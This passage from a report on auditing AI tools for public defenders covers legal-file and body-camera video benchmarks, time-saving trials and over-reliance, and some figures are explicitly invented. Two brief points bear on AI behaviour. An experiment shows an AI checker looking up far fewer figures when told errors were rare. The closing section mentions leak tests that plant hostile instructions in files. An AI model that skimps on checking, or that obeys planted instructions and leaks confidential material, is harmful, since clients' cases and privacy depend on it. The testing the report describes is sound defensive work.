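| End | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All positions | 49 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

With only ten files, the small dip in the middle could be due to chance. The effect of wording is much larger. Staff check the retrieved passages and find that for 11 of the 14 failures in the last column, the search never returned the right page. A better search model might fix those cases, but a better language model alone would not. If the search had returned the page and the model had ignored it, the office would have tried giving the model fewer passages at a time.

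Finding a single planted fact is easier than much of a lawyer's work. To judge whether a confession was voluntary, for example, a lawyer may need to combine the arrest time, a medical record and a remark in a jail call. A tool that fails the placement test is unlikely to manage this, but passing the test is only weak evidence that it can.

### Scores on long legal files

Dou and colleagues had 12 models summarize 100 civil rights lawsuits, most filed in 2025. The cases fell into five size groups, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The researchers compared each summary with one written by a legal expert on 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement.

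Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 55.3% recall and 66.6% precision. True facts that the expert had left out also counted against precision, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the model's facts were false. Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points higher than recall, so omitting facts was the main problem. The models handled filing dates well but often omitted settlements and related cases.

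Longer cases generally produced worse summaries. Between the shortest and longest groups of cases, the combined score for precision and recall (F1) fell by about 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, it fell from 53.8 to 34.1. Some of that drop came from Gemma's limit of 128,000 tokens, which forced the researchers to cut text from the end of each document. An office running an open model should check whether its software cuts off long documents without warning.

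Newer models have replaced all of these. But on Harvey's tasks, which also start from a folder of documents, even the top-scoring model in November 2026 missed something in nearly three-quarters of the tasks. How much that matters to a defender depends on what was missed, since missing an alibi is more serious than missing a formality.

Other benchmarks cover narrower parts of the problem. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gives models the full text of Supreme Court decisions and tests whether they can identify the earlier cases each one overruled. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on an archive of scanned financial records. Both could help an office choose models to try, but their documents are very different from police reports and phone data.

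### Checking a chronology

To build a chronology, the tool must find every important event and describe each one correctly. Alder County left this task out of its audit and would have to set pass marks before adding it. Lawyers would first build their own chronology from an invented file, listing each event, its time, every page that supports it and any page that contradicts it.

In an invented example, the file contains 40 important events, and the accounts of six of them conflict. The tool produces 36 entries:

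- 30 correctly describe one of the 40 events, so recall is 75%.
- Three repeat events that the tool has already listed, because several officers described them.
- Three say something that the cited page does not support, so 33 of the 36 entries (92%) have a valid source.

The office should also allow for events its lawyers did not expect. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts outside the 26-item list, with an average of 6.8 such facts. If the tool lists an event missing from the lawyers' chronology, someone should check the cited page before marking the event wrong.

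How staff use the tool can change the result. When Dou and colleagues had models go through a case chunk by chunk and update a list of facts, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the best models' summaries. An office could similarly ask for the events in each document and then have the tool merge the lists. When merging, the tool may list one event twice or combine two separate phone calls into one.

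It can also omit disagreements between documents. In the invented example, the tool shows both accounts for only two of the six conflicts. For one of the others, it gives 10:05 as the time of arrest and cites a real report. A second report lists the time as 9:40, and the client made his first statement to police at 9:50. If the earlier time is right, the client was already under arrest when he spoke, and his lawyer may be able to keep the statement out of court.

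## Testing usefulness on long body-camera video

When two police reports disagree about the time of an arrest, a body-camera recording can show which is right, but someone has to find the moment in what may be hours of video. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,225 video files from the police in Rochester, New York, released through public records requests. The files averaged an hour and a half, and the longest ran almost 12 hours. The researchers belong to OpenBWC, a project in which Rochester's police, engineers and criminologists develop AI for such footage.

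A video tool can list the events in a recording or look for a particular moment, such as a driver refusing a search. An office needs to know how many events the tool misses and how many of the events it reports never happened.

### How a model takes in a recording

A body camera typically records about 30 frames, or still images, per second. That is too many for a model to process over a long recording, so the tool selects some of them, often one per second, and may add the audio track. It can spread a fixed number of frames over the whole recording, or cut the recording into short windows for the model to process one at a time.

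Spreading the frames leaves large gaps. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on videos averaging 109 minutes. Each model generally received 128 frames per video, or 64 when it also received the audio, which is about one frame every 51 or 102 seconds. If frames are *s* seconds apart and an event lasts *d* seconds, with *d* smaller than *s*, the chance that any frame shows the event is *d* ÷ *s*. With frames 51 seconds apart, a ten-second search of a pocket would have about a 20% chance of appearing. At one frame per second, the search would certainly appear, but a half-second movement, such as a hand dropping a bag, would have a 50% chance. An office should ask the vendor how often its tool samples frames and whether it samples less often in long recordings.

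Short windows allow more frequent sampling, but they separate related events. If an officer promises leniency in the fifth minute and gets a confession in the fiftieth, a model that processes one short window at a time won't process the two events together.

Body-camera footage can also be hard to see. In *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*, Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026) labeled 428 ten-second windows from 15 Rochester recordings. In 19% of them, darkness, blur or something blocking the lens hid the setting. They then trained simple programs to classify the activity in each window. The most accurate was right on 88% of the test windows, but none detected a foot chase. Since about 81% of the labeled windows showed routine activity, a program could score well by labeling almost every window "routine".

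Shouting and overlapping voices make the audio harder for software to process. The software in the 2025 Rochester study separated two speakers well but struggled when three or more talked at once, and it sometimes began to confuse speakers in recordings longer than half an hour. The camera's microphone is on the officer, so the officer's voice is usually clearer than anyone else's, and the client's words are among those most likely to be lost.

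### Matching reported events with real ones

To score a tool, people first watch the recording and mark when each event starts and ends. They then need a rule for deciding whether an event the tool reports is the same as one they marked. The usual measure is intersection over union, the time the two intervals share divided by the total time they cover:

time overlap = seconds in both intervals ÷ seconds in either interval

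Suppose a search lasts from 10:00 to 10:20 on the recording and the tool reports it from 10:10 to 10:30. The intervals share 10 seconds and together cover 30, so the overlap is 0.33. Mustafa and Husain count a match if the overlap is at least 0.3 and the type of event is the same. Each event can be matched only once.

This rule is strict about short events and lenient about long ones. If a Taser fires for one second and the tool reports a four-second event around it, the overlap is only 0.25, although a lawyer following the timestamp would see the Taser immediately. If officers restrain someone for ten minutes and the tool reports only the last four, the overlap is 0.4, which counts as a match, but a lawyer who started watching there would miss how the restraint began. An office that wants to find specific moments in a video could also check whether the tool's start time is within ten seconds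 of the real one.

Alder County tests its commercial product on several hours of footage that the police have already released and on traffic stops that staff acted out. It adds an open video model to its own server and runs the same files through it. Lawyers have marked 40 events. These are the invented results:

| | Commercial product | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 40 | 40 |
| Reported events | 45 | 52 |
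| Matched events | 27 | 24 |
| Precision | 60% | 46% |
| Recall | 67.5% | 60% |
| F1 | 64% | 52% |
| Missed events | 13 | 16 |
| Unsupported events | 6 (13%) | 13 (25%) |

Both tools fall far short of the office's requirement to find 90% of the marked events. The 95% Wilson interval for the product's recall runs from about 52% to 80%, so even its upper end is below 90%. The office had named a driver refusing a search as the worst event to miss, and the product finds only two of the five refusals in the footage.

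The last row gives the unsupported-event rate, the share of reported events that nobody can see or hear in the recording. It is lower than the share of unmatched reports because some unmatched reports describe real events. Of the product's 18 unmatched reports, six are unsupported, eight describe real events of kinds the lawyers had not marked, and four describe marked events but give the wrong times. Accepting those four would raise recall to 77.5%, which is still too low.

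F1 alone would not show some differences that matter to a defender. A tool that reported only 30 events and matched 22 would have an F1 of 63%, almost the same as the product's, but it would miss 18 events instead of 13.

### Four systems on British police footage

Mustafa and Husain's UKBWV-27 is the closest published test to this task. They say they know of no earlier evaluation of models that analyze the video in police footage as well as the sound. The set, released in November 2026, contains 27 recordings from 16 British forces, 118 minutes in total. They compared four pipelines, each a combination of software that turns a recording into a list of events and a transcript. They built one themselves, a hybrid that uses separate models for images and audio. The other three each rely on a general model that accepts both.

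Every pipeline received one frame per second in two-minute windows that overlapped by 30 seconds. GPT-5 then sorted the reported events into 16 types, such as handcuffing, Taser use and roadside stops, without adding or removing events.

| Pipeline | Event F1 | Unsupported events | Utterances with the wrong speaker | F1, under 2 minutes | F1, over 5 minutes | F1, mostly shouting or crowd noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
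| Hybrid | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 68.3 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 64.8 | 52.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 57.2 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 53.6 | 38.4 | 37.8 |

All four models scored 13 to 17 points lower on recordings over five minutes than on those under two. This is a bad sign for discovery, because recordings there can be much longer, and the longest one tested lasted less than 16 minutes. But the evidence for a steady decline with length is thin. Only seven recordings exceeded five minutes, and Gemini did slightly better on those than on recordings of two to five minutes.

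Of the three general models, only Nemotron could run on an office's own server, and it came last on every measure in the table. Its pipeline, like all the others, still sent text to GPT-5 over the internet. The test therefore does not show how well a fully local system would work, which an office with confidential footage would need to know.

The speaker errors are at least as worrying as the missed events. The hybrid pipeline got only 5.7% of words wrong, but it failed to assign more than a quarter of utterances to the right speaker. A lawyer could read a transcript that gets the words right but attributes an officer's threat to the client. The scoring also distinguished only three roles (officer, member of the public and other). If the transcript attributed a passenger's confession to the driver, the speaker would still count as correct, because both are members of the public. Errors could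 therefore be more common in cases with several civilians than these figures suggest. However, the figures also include utterances missing from the transcript, so not every error attributed words to the wrong person.

A judge model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, labeled which reported events were unsupported. To check its accuracy, the researchers had people label 100 events without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 96. The model missed one of the 25 events that people had labeled unsupported. Because 25 is a small sample, the true miss rate could be as high as about one in five, so the published unsupported-event rates may be somewhat too low. However, the model also counted duplicates and partly correct events as unsupported, which raises the rates.

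The answer key is another weak point. Two AI models proposed the events, and people then corrected the list. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that these annotators may have overlooked events neither model proposed. If so, the real miss rates are higher than those calculated from the list. The researchers also ran each pipeline only once and reported no confidence intervals.

The set has just 53 marked events, so finding one more would raise recall by almost two points. The hybrid's 2.5-point lead over Gemini may reflect only one or two events, and the researchers used the same recordings when designing their prompts. The lead is therefore weak evidence that their system is better. The larger gap between the top two pipelines and Nemotron is more convincing.

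News outlets published 24 of the 27 recordings, mostly of serious or controversial incidents. The researchers removed studio segments and captions, but cuts in the remaining footage may have affected the results. The models' training data may also have included the videos or news reports about them. Mustafa and Husain call the set a pilot and say it does not show how reliable the systems would be in practice. They recommend that a person check every output against the footage before using it in a record. A supported event matches the recording, but the recording shows the encounter from the officer's position and may start late.

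### Accurate captions that leave out half the events

A tool can avoid false statements by describing very little. In *BodyCam-VQA*, Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and completeness separately on footage released by Chicago's police oversight office. They cut 40 recordings into 359 one-minute clips and had models write a detailed caption for each. Accuracy was the share of a caption's statements that agreed with what people had noted about the clip. Completeness was the share of the clip's important events that the caption included.

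In the simplest approach, Gemini 2.5 Flash processed the clip once and wrote a summary, which scored 0.86 for accuracy but only 0.51 for completeness. Qwen3-VL, an open model, was equally accurate but included only a quarter of the important events.

The researchers improved the summaries by adding a second model that generates questions about details the first summary may have missed. The video model processes the clip again to answer them, and a language model combines everything into a new caption. In one clip, the first summary described a single officer chasing a man and using a Taser. After a question about whether other officers were present, the final caption mentioned several. A defender would want to know this because each additional officer is a possible witness with a camera.

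The most accurate version of the system scored 0.91 for accuracy but included only about 55% of the important events on average. The best completeness score, from a different version, was 0.65. The clips were one minute long, so the difficulty of searching hours of footage doesn't explain the omissions. Gemini helped write the captions and was also one of the two models that graded their completeness. It gave every version a higher score than the other model did.

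More detail also led to new mistakes, such as a longer caption that placed an injured man in the yard next to the one where he was lying. Gupta and colleagues found that speakers were hard to identify because the officer wearing the camera is out of view and the system receives the transcript separately from the video.

Four of the nine researchers work for Axon, a major supplier of body cameras and evidence software to police, and the paper presents the system partly as a way to help officers write reports. This does not make the results unreliable, and the completeness scores are unflattering. But the researchers chose which details counted as important, and a defense lawyer might have chosen others. They also took their clips from high-action recordings, whereas a defender may care more about a quiet conversation before an arrest.

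### Footage that a tool calls "boring"

Some tools sort footage so that people can watch the most important parts first. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs entirely on local computers, including a single machine with a 16-gigabyte graphics card. It uses the audio and one frame per second to label each 30-second window "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch". On 993 Rochester recordings, it labeled 67% of the windows "Boring".

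Two trained reviewers then labeled 500 of the windows without seeing the tool's labels. One marked 278 as worth reviewing and the other marked 59, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.17). The first reviewer had also marked almost all of those 59, so the two differed mainly in how much they considered worth reviewing.

Skipping the "boring" windows would have missed 147 of the 278 windows the first reviewer chose, including 42 of the 90 they considered high priority. It would also have missed more than 40% of the stricter reviewer's choices. The tool was better at ranking footage. Of the 25 windows it scored highest for unusual activity, the first reviewer considered 60% high priority, compared with 18% of all 500. A defender could use such a ranking to decide what to watch first, but shouldn't skip footage because it ranks low.

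Defenders would probably disagree with the tool more often than these reviewers did, because the tool's categories reflect police training and oversight. An officer standing beside a car for ten minutes looks uneventful, but the length of a traffic stop can affect whether it was lawful.

OmniEye also answers questions about footage, using a method worth copying. It first searches the descriptions it wrote when it processed the recording. Because it wrote them before anyone asked a question, they may not mention the detail a lawyer wants. It therefore runs the model again on the windows it found, this time with the question included, and can cite only windows it has rechecked. It doesn't recheck windows that the first search missed. In a small trial, all 16 answers came with timestamps, which shows that the citation system worked but doesn't establish that the answers were right.

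A defender's office may not be able to run its own test of the system, because Keita and colleagues share the source code only with verified law enforcement and public safety agencies that request it.

### What hour-long video benchmarks measure

General video benchmarks are much larger than the tests on police footage, and the best scores on some are high. Most consist of multiple-choice questions about films, sports, lectures and other public videos. According to *RIDGE* (2026), LVBench has 1,549 questions about 103 videos averaging over an hour. *VTree* (2026) reports a score of 84.4% on LVBench in November, using Gemini 3.5 Flash with software that organizes a video into a searchable tree. The same model alone scored 11.7 points lower, so the score depends on the system around the model, as it does in legal research.

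LVBench is a poor guide to body-camera footage in one important way. It uses videos chosen to be understandable without sound, but what people say during a police stop is often the evidence.

Another benchmark, Video-MME, covers videos of up to an hour. The *Video-MME v2* page reports that scores on it are approaching the maximum, while users still find the models less capable than the rankings suggest. The second version has 800 videos and 3,200 questions. *FrameRouter* (2026) explains that the questions come in related groups of four, and that some of the scores reward a model for answering a whole group consistently. In *WeMM-Video* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash scores 86.4 on the first version and 55.6 on the second. But the videos in the second version average only about ten minutes.

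| Benchmark | Length of videos | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 11 seconds to one hour | 90.1% (Gemini 3.5 Flash with VTree) |
| LVBench | Over an hour on average | 84.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash with VTree) |
| Video-MME-v2 | About 10 minutes on average | 55.6 (Gemini 3.0 Flash) |
| VideoOdyssey | 109 minutes on average | 56.3% on visual questions, 46.1% on questions needing sound and vision (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
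| DramaVQA | Up to tens of hours | Close to random guessing on the longest videos |

VideoOdyssey is closer to a defender's task because many of its questions require watching a long stretch of video. On average, a person would need to watch 16 minutes continuously to answer a visual question. People scored 84.4% on the visual questions and 80.7% on those that also needed sound, far above the best model's scores. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since the test in May 2026.

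He and colleagues also gave models the exact part of the video that contained the answer. When that part was shorter than 30 seconds, accuracy generally rose by more than 20 points, so the models had often failed because they didn't find the right moment. Adding a search system helped much less, raising GPT-5.2's score on a smaller set of questions from 50.7% to 52.7%. The gain came mostly from questions about short moments, while scores fell on questions that required between three minutes and an hour of continuous viewing.

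Tools that work on short clips may fail on recordings that last most of a day. *DramaVQA* (2026) tests models on television dramas running for tens of hours, and models that do reasonably well on its shortest videos fall to near-random guessing on the longest. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) similarly notes that as videos get longer, results depend heavily on which frames the tool samples and how much the model can take in.

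A multiple-choice question specifies what to look for and includes the right answer among its options, whereas a lawyer reviewing discovery may not know there is anything to find. Even a score of 90% on such questions would therefore be poor evidence that a tool can list the important events in a police recording.

### What a defense benchmark would add

The event types in UKBWV-27 show why defenders need their own benchmark. Mustafa and Husain based the tasks on meetings with two members of a police service and did not consult defense lawyers. Their 16 event types include an assault on officers, but none specifically covers a person refusing a search or asking for a lawyer.

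A defense benchmark would start with those requests. One of the most useful would be to find the Miranda warning. This would be hardest when nobody gives the warning, because confirming that requires checking the whole recording. Staff could act out the same arrest twice, with the warning in only one version, and count how often the tool gets each right. In a third version, the sound could cut out at the point where the warning would come, so the correct answer would be that the recording doesn't show whether the officer gave it.

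The test footage should last for hours and include long stretches when little happens. Testers could place the same event at different points in a ten-minute recording and a four-hour one to measure how much length alone reduces a tool's performance. They would also need footage from several cameras at the same incident. UKBWV-27 and BodyCam-VQA score each recording or clip separately, and the OmniEye reviewers graded single windows. In a real case, one officer's camera might show the client's hands while another records what the client said. A good tool would connect the two, even if the cameras' clocks are out of sync, and list the event once.

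The test should include some events that the police report omits. If testers scored the tool only on events in the report, it could get full marks for repeating what the lawyer already has. For example, the report might state that the driver agreed to a search, while the footage shows an officer opening the trunk before asking. Testers could run the tool with and without the report to see whether having it makes the tool overlook the conflict.

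The results should list missed events and unsupported events separately, by type. A lawyer can check an unsupported event against the video at its timestamp and reject it, but a missed event has no timestamp to check. The results should also include a separate score for speaker errors, based on individual people rather than roles.

Defenders could also use such scores to challenge AI output from the other side. Mustafa and Husain suggest that if police use these systems, the defense could seek disclosure of the tool's output and error rates. A lawyer who receives an AI-generated police summary of video would then have a reason to ask how often that tool misses events or names the wrong speaker in similar footage.

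## Measuring whether the tool saves time once its output is checked

To learn whether a tool saves time overall, an office should measure the net saving:

net saving = time to do the task by hand − (time to run the tool + time to check its output + time to repair its errors)

Only staff time counts, so a tool that runs overnight while nobody waits for it adds just the minutes needed to set it up. The time saved is then expressed as a percentage of the time the task takes by hand. Alder County, the invented office, requires at least 20%.

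### How a fast tool can save nothing

The footage in Alder County's video test lasts four hours. These are the invented times for listing its important events:

| Staff minutes | By hand | With the product, checking only the events it reports | With the product, watching everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tool | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Watching or checking | 240 | 45 | 240 |
| Writing or repairing the list | 60 | 20 | 45 |
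| Total | 300 | 80 | 300 |
| Net saving | – | 220 (73%) | 0 |

The 73% saving comes from not looking for the 13 events that the product missed. Once the lawyer looks for them, the saving disappears.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) argues that anyone who reports time saved should also report the errors that got through. It suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors to get the minutes saved per error. The tool is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth less than that much time. Here the result is 220 ÷ 13, or about 17 minutes per missed event, assuming that a lawyer watching everything would have caught all 13. Saving 17 minutes might justify missing a greeting, but not a driver's refusal of a search. Because the harm of missing a refusal can't sensibly be measured in minutes, Alder County separately limits how many events a tool may miss.

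The need to check output also limits how much time a better model can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. Even a perfect, instant draft could make the work only about 3.7 times as fast if an expert reviewed it. OpenAI's announced figure of roughly 100 times faster than experts includes only the model's time.

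### Why some errors are cheap to catch

A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a minute or two, but the only sure way to find an event that a tool missed in 200 hours of footage is to watch all 200 hours. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) calls the first kind of error commission and the second omission, and argues that reviewing the output cannot catch omissions even in principle. Watching a random sample of the footage would show roughly how much the tool misses, but it would not find most of the missed events.

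The time a tool saves also depends on the form of its output. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone saved no time. This is probably because a highlight takes the reader to the original words, whereas a careful reader has to check a summary against the whole document.

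### What trials of police and lawyers found

Stammbach and colleagues note that there are very few real-world evaluations of AI in public defender offices, so most of the evidence comes from related work.

A police trial gives the clearest warning that an AI drafting tool may not save time. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports as usual or with Draft One, an Axon product that drafts reports from body-camera audio and used GPT-4 at the time. They measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports and found no significant difference between the two groups.

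The trial's main estimate was too imprecise to be much use because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. An estimate that reduced the influence of those reports showed about 2% less time, with a 95% interval from roughly 20% less to 20% more. The trial therefore rules out a saving anywhere near the 82% reported by an officer quoted in Axon's publicity, but it doesn't rule out a modest saving.

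Adams and colleagues suggest that officers already used templates and that much of the work is entering data about people and property, which Draft One did not do. Barter, a police lieutenant, gave a simpler explanation. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," he said, in a Forbes quote reproduced in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Officers had to remove irrelevant material, correct mistakes and add facts the tool had missed. The trial recorded only total time, so it cannot show which explanation matters more. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and EFF, a digital rights group, reports that reviewing the drafts had used up some of the time saved.

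Trials with law students have been much more favorable. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students consistently faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools: Vincent AI, a legal product that answers from retrieved sources, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), 127 students completed six assignments with one of the tools or without AI.

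Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks, but these figures are not the percentage of time saved. Even if the whole gain came from speed, a 50% rise in productivity would cut the time for a task by only a third. Michigan Law (2025) reports that quality improved in four tasks but not in drafting a contract. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* adds that o1-preview introduced some hallucinations, while students using Vincent AI produced about as many as those without AI. The tasks included analyzing complaints and writing persuasive letters, so the results are good evidence about legal writing but weak evidence about reviewing discovery.

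The trial by Worledge and colleagues more closely resembles discovery review. They gave 66 law students real debt-collection files, averaging about 55 pages, and had them check seven legal requirements in each. Students did half the work with an AI assistant that recommended an answer and linked it to highlighted quotations in the file.

 The other students had only the files and the same checklist.

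With the assistant, students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They saved the most time, 30% to 34%, on requirements where the evidence was scattered across several pages. Confirming a quotation was faster than finding it. The saving was smaller and not statistically significant for tracing who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning. A checklist also makes omissions easier to notice, because a requirement without evidence stands out, but a defender who doesn't know what a file contains has no such list.

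The main field study comes from legal aid. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people paid AI tools for up to two months, and 90% said they became more productive. But only a quarter reported a medium to high increase, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. Chien and Kim randomly chose some participants for extra help, such as office hours, and that group did better. Because everyone had the tools, the study shows the value of the extra help but cannot show how much time AI saved.

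People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the Manchester trial, 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Lijo describes a similar result from a study by the research group METR, in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks. They took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools and misjudged the effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. A follow-up later that year pointed to a time saving, so an office should repeat its measurements when the tools change.

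### When people trust the tool too much

Over-reliance means accepting incorrect output. Williams measures reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. An office needs both rates, because a lawyer who rejected everything would catch every error but save no time.

In the debt-collection trial, students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed these losses, but the losses can be larger when a tool is bad at the task. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants without AI got a business problem right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it averaged 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time.

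Experienced reviewers do not always check well. Adams et al. had 92 police supervisors assess 80 reports from the Manchester trial without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate and less complete than the others, but approved about 22% of each group.

Revising with AI can make good legal work worse. In a 2026 trial with about 100 law students, those who used AI to summarize legal sources worked faster and did 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. But when all the students revised a memo with AI at the end, some of the strongest memos got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* notes that students had only 20 minutes for the revision, so haste may be part of the cause.

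Lijo's own experiment suggests logging whether lawyers open the cited pages, which an office can do easily. He had an AI model check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The model caught every error when he told it the true error rate, but when he told it the rate was 3%, it checked far less, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. Every missed error was in a line that the model had never looked up. People may behave differently from the model.

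### Nineteen hours of footage in two

Sonday (2025), in *JusticeText*, gives a typical vendor's account of time saved. JusticeText sells software that transcribes and searches recordings for defense lawyers. An investigator in Nevada reportedly used it to review nearly 19 hours of footage from 21 body-camera videos in two hours. In another case, it cut the review of 157 court videos from an estimated 140 hours to 12.

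| The vendor's account | What a trial would have to record |
|---|---|
| The review took two hours | Whether that includes setting up the tool, checking its output and repairing errors |
| It saved about 17 hours | How long comparable footage takes by hand, and how much of it staff would have watched |
| The tool flagged several constitutional issues | Which flags were right, and what the tool missed in the rest of the footage |
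| One investigator worked on one case | Results from several people and cases, chosen before anyone knew the outcome |

The account may be accurate, but even at double speed, a person can watch only four hours of footage in two hours, so the investigator must have relied on transcripts and flags for most of it. Sonday doesn't report what the transcripts and flags missed. Some of the 21 videos may also show the same incident from different cameras, in which case a person working without the tool might have skipped some of them.

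### A trial one office can run

Alder County wants to measure the net time saved on questions about case files. It still keeps closed cases off the commercial product, so it tests the open model on anonymized closed cases and the product on invented files. It compares each test separately with work done by hand.

Twelve lawyers who have not worked on the cases take part. In each test, a lawyer answers ten questions about each of four files, using the tool for two files and working by hand on the other two. Software randomly decides which files get the tool and in what order. This design compares each lawyer's results with and without the tool, so a naturally fast reader doesn't distort the result.

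The lawyers log the minutes they spend running the tool, checking its answers and correcting them, and stop the clock when they take a phone call. The police trial could not separate working time from interruptions because it used only the times when officers opened and submitted reports. Other lawyers then grade all the final answers without knowing which ones involved AI.

To measure over-reliance, staff run the tool in advance and alter its answers for one of each lawyer's two files. They add one false statement and delete one important fact, such as a second witness. The lawyers know the answers may contain errors, but not where. The office calculates the net time saved only from the unaltered files, because planted errors create repair work that the tool did not cause. Afterwards, staff delete the altered answers so that nobody mistakes them for real work.

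These are the invented results:

| | Commercial product, invented files | Open model, closed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average time by hand | 120 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Running the tool | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Checking | 61 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Repairing | 20 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Net saving | 34 minutes (28%) | 21 minutes (14%) |
| Planted false statements caught | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
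| Planted omissions caught | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The product meets the 20% mark and the open model does not. But with only 12 lawyers, the product's true time saving could plausibly be between 15% and 41%. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because the closed cases are messier than the invented files.

The lawyers caught most of the false statements but few of the omissions, so part of the measured time saving came from not looking for what the answers left out. Real omissions may be even harder to catch. Lijo warns that planted errors can make checking look better than it is, and people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. The office should plant few errors and model them on mistakes the tool has made.

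The two tests together take about 200 hours of lawyers' time. A smaller office could test only the tool it is more likely to adopt.

### When the alternative is no review

All these comparisons assume that someone would otherwise do the work by hand. The Texas discovery logs showed that this is often untrue. Cheong and colleagues cite Louisiana defenders with as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each. Prosecutors have the same problem. Mustafa and Husain describe a year-long London trial in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video. Officers reported that prosecutors were often unable to view footage.

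Hurried review can be almost as bad as none. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt-collection file like those the law students reviewed. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for judgment and found that six had defects serious enough to block judgment, but the court had granted all 92.

When material would otherwise go unreviewed, using a tool takes time rather than saving it, and the question is whether this is the best use of that time. In Alder County's video example, a lawyer spends 80 minutes using the product and checking the events it reports, and finds 27 of the 40 events. In the same 80 minutes without the tool, the lawyer could review a little over a quarter of the footage and would find about 11 events if they were evenly spread. For footage that nobody would otherwise watch, the product is clearly the better use of the lawyer's time, even though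 it failed the office's test.

The argument does not justify using the tool on footage that lawyers already watch. Suppose they now watch 40% of the footage and find every event in it. If they switched entirely to the tool, they would find 67.5% of all events but miss some that they now catch. If they kept watching that 40% and used the tool on the rest, they would find about 80%.

A partial review can also give false reassurance. A lawyer who knows that nobody has watched the footage may ask for more time before advising a client to plead guilty, but a lawyer who sees a tidy list of events in the file may not. Alder County therefore marks such files "searched by software, not watched" and records which parts a person has seen.

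## Running the audit on commercial products and on open models

How much of the audit an office can do depends on how it gets the model. The office can buy a finished product, run an open model on its own machine, or have a programmer write software that sends requests to a supplier's model through an application programming interface (API).

### What an office can see and control

| | Finished product | Model through an API | Open model on the office's machine |
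|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor chooses it and may switch | The office picks one and keeps it until the supplier retires it | Stays the same until the office replaces the file |
| Hidden instructions | The vendor writes them and rarely shows them | The office writes its own; the supplier may add filters | The office can read all of them |
| Logs | Whatever the vendor shows | Every request and answer, but not what the supplier does with them | Every step, including the passages the search found |
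| Exact repeat of a test | Usually impossible | Partly possible | Nearly possible |

The hidden instructions that a vendor adds to every request, such as an order to answer only from the case file, can matter as much as the model. Strong confidentiality instructions can greatly reduce leaks, so a vendor that shortened its instructions could raise the leak rate without changing the model.

Guha and colleagues call for standardized settings, but an office that buys a commercial product usually can't change them. It can record the date of each run and repeat some items the same day to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. An office that runs an open model on its own machine can keep the model file, software and settings constant, though answers may still differ slightly when the machine processes several requests at once.

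Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Even with open weights, an office therefore can't rule out that a model was trained on a public test file.

### Contract terms that limit testing

Some contracts may forbid the tests an office most needs. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) bars customers from circumventing the AI's safeguards and from using it "to prompt the services to violate the Agreement". A leak test that plants a hostile instruction could break these rules even if every file in it is fictitious, and the policy makes no exception for testing.

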